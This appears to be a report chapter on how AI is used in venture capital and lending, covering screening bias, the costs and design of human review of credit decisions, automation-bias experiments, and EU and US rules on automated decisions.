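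*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 30 people at VC firms, mostly in Europe and North America, that make substantial use of AI. The interviews took place between May and December 2025. The firms used AI to find and score start-ups, search documents and draft investment memos. At nearly all of them, people still made the final decision.

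Interviewees gave several reasons. The funds' backers had entrusted their money to particular partners and expected those partners to answer for it. Some firms had tried letting a model cast an advisory vote, but found that it agreed too readily and was too hard to interpret. Many also believed that judging founders takes a gut feeling that comes from meeting them. Hellmann and colleagues largely accept this and expect such human skills to become firms' main advantage once everyone has similar software. The interviews are good evidence of what investors believe, but investors have an interest in believing that their intuition is irreplaceable, and the study did not measure returns.

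Two firms went further. At one, the investment committee consisted of two partners and a model, and it considered a deal only if the model recommended it. The model could therefore block an investment but not make one alone. The other firm had no committee and invested automatically when several models recommended the same deal. It never led a funding round, so it joined deals on preset terms.

ADIN, a product launched in March 2025, also gives agents a vote. Product Hunt's *ADIN* (2025) describes agents that evaluate deals in minutes, predict what a company will be worth, vote on investments and recommend whether to fund them, in combination with human expertise. An agent can vote on or recommend an investment without having the power to release money. To tell who decided an ADIN investment, we would need to know whether people could overrule the agents and whether they ever did. At Boardy,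 the matchmaking chatbot with a planned fund, the founder makes the final decision.

However, earlier screening may limit how much the final decision matters. One firm told Hellmann and colleagues that its system sorts through about 1,000 start-ups a week and forwards a few dozen. Another estimated that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. If software cuts the 100 start-ups to 20 and drops the outlier, even a partner with perfect judgment can only pick the modest winners and triple the money. If the outlier stays on the list, the same partner could make 100 times the money on that one investment.

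Some firms deliberately let more weak companies through screening to avoid missing unusual founders. This is sensible when missing an outlier costs 99 times as much as backing a failure, though it takes up partners' time. Founders have also begun rewriting their websites to match the keywords they think the software screens for. An investor who meets them can often tell substance from presentation, but may never meet a better company with a plainer website if the software has already screened it out.

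### Bias against founders

Lyonnet and Stern also compared the weight investors gave to particular traits with how well those traits predicted an exit. Relative to the usual funding rate, male founders were 1.4 times more likely to get venture capital than their sex justified. The figure was two times for founders based in Paris and three times for graduates of France's elite schools.

The researchers think investors confuse what successful founders look like with who is likely to succeed. Suppose 60 of 1,000 founders went to elite schools, and three of the ten founders who succeed are among them. The stereotype has some truth in it, because elite graduates make up 30% of the successful founders but only 6% of all founders. Yet 95% of elite graduates fail, and seven of the ten successful founders went to other schools. An investor who funds mainly elite graduates will overpay for most of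 them and miss most of the founders who succeed. Davenport likewise found that investors relied too heavily on founders' backgrounds, especially when the start-up itself was weak.

The model that exposed these mistakes used the founder's sex as an input. That is reasonable for studying investors, but a firm that copied the model to choose companies would be judging founders partly by sex. Lyonnet and Stern say they did not design the model for choosing companies.

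Connections matter as well as traits. Emmanuel Yimfor, a finance professor at Columbia, told the podcast The Agentic Allocator that Black and Hispanic founders raise about 40% less venture capital than other founders with the same patents, schools and track records. In related work on men and women who had founded a successful start-up together, he found that the women raised less for their next companies than the men did. The racial gap disappears in accelerators and grant programmes where anyone can apply, and Yimfor concludes that the main obstacle is whom founders can reach. People who apply to accelerators may differ from those who approach investors privately, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the better results that data-driven firms had outside their networks.

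Software could help by reading every pitch that arrives, including those from founders with no introduction. But Yimfor warns that a firm that uses embeddings to find start-ups similar to its past investments will get more founders like those it already knew, and that the similarity score may reflect race, sex or schooling without anyone intending it. He does not estimate how large this risk is.

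*Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), which provides the only estimate of the overall effect, compared similar portfolios from firms that did and did not use data-driven methods. It found that adopting these methods increased successful exits and reduced racial bias, but increased gender bias and bias in favour of local companies. A firm that checked only one of these outcomes would have misjudged its software.

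Some of the firms in the Oxford interviews hide founders' gender from their models or give less weight to famous schools and employers. Others leave out founder data altogether, and several rejected tools that are supposed to read a founder's face or voice, partly because these could penalise less expressive people. Hiding gender leaves its proxies in the data, as hiding race does in lending. A lender can check its model against thousands of repayments, but a fund that makes four investments a year would need decades to learn from its own results whether it had been turning away good founders. The fund therefore has to test its screening tool directly, by changing the name or the school on a pitch and seeing whether the score changes.

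## Which decisions people should review, and how

A lender that wants people to review lending decisions has to choose which ones. A loan officer can sign off on every case or see only those that software flags. Refused applicants can appeal to a person, and auditors can check samples of past decisions. People can also set the policy and limits and leave individual decisions to software. These arrangements catch different mistakes and vary widely in cost, so a lender may want to combine several.

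### What review costs

If a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time officers working 160 hours a month. Reviewing only the 10% of applications closest to the cut-off takes 500 hours, or about three officers.

On a fixed budget, the lender has to choose between reviewing some files thoroughly and all of them briefly. The same three officers could look at all 10,000 files if they spent three minutes on each, and the lender could then tell regulators that a person approves every loan. But three minutes is too short to phone an applicant or compare pay slips with a bank statement.

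The table assumes 200 appeals a month and an audit sample of 200 files, at 30 minutes each.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every case | 5,000 | Misread documents, missing context, unsupported reasons | Gaps between groups, refusals that coincide across lenders |
| A person sees the 10% closest to the cut-off | 500 | Mistakes that a phone call could settle | Confident errors |
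| Refused applicants can appeal | 100 | False records, some wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals, people who don't appeal or never got an offer |
| Auditors check decisions afterwards | 100, plus data analysis | Gaps between groups, outdated risk estimates, careless reviewers | Rare errors, and most harm to applicants before the audit |
| People set policy and limits | None for single files | Wrong goals, sudden changes in lending | Mistakes about one applicant |

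### What one file cannot show

An officer who reviews 320 files a month might see 32 from a minority group. If the lender approves 57% of that group and 60% of everyone else, the officer could not reliably detect the gap, because with 32 files the margin of error on the group's approval rate is about 17 percentage points either way. Over a year the lender would have about 12,000 applications from that group, which would shrink the margin to less than one point. An analyst could then see the gap and check whether differences in risk explain it.

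When several lenders wrongly refuse the same applicant, the mistake is even harder to find. If five lenders use the same model, the reviewer at each one sees a single refusal that looks reasonable. Several recent inquiries on the credit report might suggest that other lenders have turned the applicant down, but not that they all made the same mistake. A lender's own audit can't establish that either, because doing so requires records from several lenders, which a financial supervisor could collect.

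Auditors also need to read some files, since a database may not show that a refusal notice cites a fact that was never in the application. Auditing is much better at measuring common faults than at finding rare ones. If 5% of notices cite such a fact, a sample of 200 should include about ten of them, but the sample has only an 18% chance of including an error that affects one file in 1,000.

### Borderline cases and confident errors

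Sending borderline applications to people makes sense because a phone call is more likely to justify reversing a narrow refusal than a clear one. The $10,000 loan breaks even at an 11.8% chance of default, so the model would refuse an applicant with a 12% chance. If a phone call could sort such applicants into two groups of equal size, with 7% and 17% chances of default, the lender could fund the safer group and gain an average of $162 per applicant called.

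This routing depends on the model's estimate being roughly right. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people's records, the model might put a woman's chance of default at 45% when it is really 5%. Her file is then far from the cut-off, so no officer opens it. Forged pay slips can have the opposite effect, making a 45% risk look like 5%. The applicant is very unlikely to appeal against the approval, and the loan loses $2,260 on average, about as much as 140 loans to people with a 12% chance of default.

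A lender can catch some confident errors by flagging files for other reasons, such as an income that doesn't match the bank deposits, a very large loan or an unusual combination of facts. It can also flag files for which two models give different estimates, though both will be wrong if they use the same forged pay slip. The lender still needs to check a small random sample from the whole range of estimates, because only this check doesn't depend on guessing in advance what the mistakes look like.

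### Appeals

Appeals direct officers to applicants who have reason to think the decision was wrong and who often know things the lender doesn't. The woman with the mixed-up credit report can explain the mistake in a sentence if the refusal notice told her which record counted against her. But people who lack time or confidence may not appeal even when they have a good case, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that a model works well.

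The review workload could also grow quickly. If the lender refuses 4,000 applicants a month and 5% of them appeal, officers need 100 hours to review the 200 cases. Once borrowers' agents can write appeals for almost nothing, all 4,000 might appeal, which would take 2,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than 12 officers. The lender could ask for evidence of a specific mistake, such as a corrected credit report, and have software check whether the new fact changes the decision before an officer sees the case.

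### Limits instead of single decisions

People can control an agent without reading its loan files by deciding how much it may lend, to whom and when it must stop. For example, a data fault might make a lender's agent rate every applicant as a 5% default risk when the true average is 20%. The agent would then approve all of the roughly 330 people who apply each day, and the lender would lose an average of about $185,000 a day. The defaults would take months to appear, but the approval rate would jump immediately. A rule that pauses the agent if the approval rate moves by more than ten percentage points could stop it within hours.

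The same rule would catch a sudden fall in approvals after a vendor raises its risk estimates. Managers could then check whether the economy justifies the change before they refuse thousands of people. But the rule would not help the woman with the mixed-up credit report, so a lender that relies on limits still needs appeals.

Reviewing the closest 10%, hearing 200 appeals and reading a random sample of 200 files would take 700 hours a month. That would require between four and five officers instead of 31, plus some analysts to study the full set of records. Software would make most of the decisions, so the arrangement depends on how well those few officers do their work.

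### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can come from misplaced trust or from a sensible wish to save effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a simple model to explain how a better machine can lead to worse decisions.

In the model, an applicant is either good or bad, and the machine gives a signal s between 0 and 1. The machine is more precise when the parameter a is higher. If half the applicants are good, an applicant with signal s is good with probability s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)). The reviewer can follow the machine or pay a cost C to find out the truth. C is expressed as a fraction of the value of a right answer, so the reviewer checks only when the probability that the machine is wrong is at least C.

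When C is 0.1 and a is 2, the machine alone is right 75% of the time, the reviewer checks 80% of the files, and together they get 1% of the decisions wrong. When a is 3 and C is unchanged, the machine alone is right 87.5% of the time, but the reviewer checks only 41% of the files, and the share of wrong decisions rises to 1.6%. A much better machine would lower that share again.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions from a less accurate AI. But in this example, the reviewer does about half as much checking with the more accurate AI, and the effort saved is worth more than the accuracy lost in the final decisions. A lender that pays for officers' time might reasonably prefer it. The model also assumes that checking always finds the truth, which no loan officer can guarantee.

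### An experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the applicants with strong maths skills. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so every decision had a right answer. One group worked without AI. The other groups each had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was.

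Recruiters followed the 85% AI 74% of the time and the 75% AI 53% of the time. They spent about 20 seconds on each application both without AI and with the 85% AI, and roughly 10 seconds more with the 75% AI. The number of clicks, another measure of effort, hardly differed.

Recruiters with the worse AI also scored slightly higher on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account. On simple right-or-wrong decisions, they led by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the gains with the worse AI, but they did worse than novices when the AI was nearly perfect because they overruled it too often.

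The recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own and about 74% of the time with the AI that was 85% accurate. They would have done much better by accepting all of its recommendations. The experiment therefore supports automating the decision at least as much as it supports giving people a worse AI.

In the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier, the German bankers and the Zhejiang loan officers often departed from the AI's advice. But the bankers made their own judgment first, and the officers had about 30 minutes with each applicant. An officer who has three minutes and sees the model's answer first is more likely to follow it.

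### People with risk scores

Reviewers are useful only if they can tell when a model is wrong. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) with 732 online workers in the United States, who each estimated the chance of default for 40 LendingClub borrowers. A prediction p scored 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A prediction of 20% scored 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if not.

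| Who made the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.757 |
| Person who saw the model's estimate, then learned the outcome after each prediction | 0.779 |
| Person who saw the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| Person who predicted first, then saw the estimate and could revise | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

People did better with the model's help than without it, but no better than the model alone. They could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own, and in two versions of the test the more confident participants did worse. Explaining the model's estimate did not raise scores, although the version with explanations was the only version of the lending test in which people relied on the model more when it was more accurate.

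Participants did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the model's, partly because their first guesses improved once they had seen how the model rated other borrowers. In a parallel test on bail decisions, this order also greatly reduced racial bias in how people responded to the model. Telling participants the outcomes made their predictions worse, because they began to predict 0% or 100% far more often. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so an officer learns little from one outcome about whether 20% was a good estimate. Lenders should instead show officers how large groups of similar loans turned out.

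The participants were not loan officers, and they were given the same seven facts as the model, so the results can't rule out that an officer with soft information would do better. They apply more directly to a reviewer who only rereads the file the model used.

Risk scores can also change how much risk people accept. In their 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked some participants to predict defaults on government home-improvement loans and others to decide whether to lend. They compared the groups to separate changes in people's estimates from changes in their willingness to take a risk. Risk scores made the estimates more accurate but also made people refuse more applicants at the same perceived risk. The researchers estimate that this extra caution cut lending by 8.3%.

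A lender that adds a risk score to the officer's screen may tighten its policy without meaning to. Showing the break-even point next to the score might help, but Green and Chen did not test this.

### A fair score and a biased reviewer

A lender can remove race or sex from a model and still get unequal decisions if the person who reads the score is biased. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically how this happens.

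In one example, applicants in two groups all have a 10% chance of default. An officer wrongly believes that the chance is 8% in group A and 18% in group B, an average of 13%. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone 10%. The officer learns from this that the average is three points lower than expected and lowers both estimates by three points, to 5% and 15%. The officer then approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. The lender would have approved both groups if it had used the model alone.

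If the model instead gave a separate estimate for each group, the officer would see 10% for both and could correct the false belief. Removing group information from the model can therefore leave a reviewer's prejudice uncorrected. The example assumes that the officer trusts the data and is mistaken about group B but does not dislike it. An officer who wanted to refuse group B could ignore either kind of estimate.

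Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed strangers' scores on a maths test. Participants saw the average score of similar people, either for men and women together or for each sex separately. With the combined averages, they guessed that women had done worse than men overall, although women had done slightly better. With separate averages, the difference in their guesses disappeared.

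These results are preliminary, and their cause differed somewhat from the one in the model. Participants rated men and women of the same age and education about equally, but misunderstood how education related to scores for each sex. The experiment also did not involve loans.

US lenders can't simply adopt the remedy, since a separate credit score for each race or sex would be disparate treatment. They can hide names and other signs of group membership from reviewers who don't need them, though this is impossible when the officer meets the applicant. They can also audit the decisions people make with the model, because testing the model alone would miss the problem.

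### When EU law treats a score as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. TLT's *SCHUFA case* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

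Having an employee sign off on the score may not be enough for a lender to avoid the ban. The CJEU held in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (*OQ v Land Hessen*, case C-634/21) that the score itself counts as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

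Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court did not set a percentage. A lender whose officers confirm 99 of every 100 refusals would look much like the bank in the case, while one whose officers often reach a different result after speaking to applicants would have a better argument. Having a person sign the file is not enough if the score determines the decision in practice.

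Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, has to comply with Article 22. This may be harder for the agency because it usually has no contract with the applicant.

A European lender therefore has two main options. It can automate under one of the exceptions and provide people to hear objections, or it can give officers a real part in the original decision. GDPR does not require a person to approve every loan.

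### The AI Act's later deadline

Under the EU AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores are high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires lenders that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

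These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them for credit assessment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new date applies to both suppliers and the companies that use their systems, and gives Europe's standards committee time to publish compliance standards. Lenders must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

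Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The delay still matters to lenders, because until December 2027 an applicant who wants a person to review a refusal has to rely mainly on GDPR.

### What US bank guidance leaves out

In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) focuses on testing models before use, comparing their predictions with outcomes and monitoring them as conditions change. It does not recommend that a person approve each loan. This fits the view that lenders should control the system rather than individual decisions.

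The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts analyse a model critically and can get it changed. They need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank. The guidance also advises banks to consider risks that several models share, for example because they use the same data. A bank can check its own models for shared risks, but not those of its competitors. Banks still need to test models they buy from vendors.

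Banks do not have to follow this guidance. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance leaves out fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these two kinds of AI are new and changing quickly. If a bank uses an LLM agent to read the documents, a scoring model to estimate the risk and a set of rules to make the decision, the guidance covers only the scoring model. The bank could test that model thoroughly and still make a bad loan because the agent counted a gift as income. The regulators leave banks to work out suitable controls for the agent and the rules.

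In *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, the OCC, the national bank regulator, also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models. It said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

### What makes a review meaningful

An officer needs the authority to change the system's decision, and overriding it should not be much harder than agreeing with it. If an override takes a long form and a manager's signature while agreeing takes one click, officers will agree too often. The lender can ask for a short written reason in both cases. It also has to set targets that leave enough time for a proper review. If each review takes 30 minutes, an officer can finish 16 files in an eight-hour day, so a target of 40 allows only 12 minutes per file.

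The officer also needs information that the model lacked, or at least the original documents, because a summary by the LLM that made the recommendation may repeat its mistakes. Green and Chen's results suggest asking officers for their own estimate before showing them the model's. This takes longer, so it suits the 1,000 flagged files better than all 10,000.

For each case, the lender should record the officer's first estimate, the model's estimate, the final decision, the reason for any change and, if it made the loan, how the borrower repaid. The lender can then calculate whether the loans made after an officer reverses a refusal make money and whether the officer's overrides favour one group.

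A lender can check whether officers who nearly always agree with the model are paying attention by mixing in test files with known mistakes, such as a bank statement that contradicts the stated income. A record of overrides cannot show this. If a team of officers receives 20 test files a month and catches the mistakes in 16, its agreement with the model on other files is some evidence that those files were sound. If it catches only two, its review adds little to the model's decisions.
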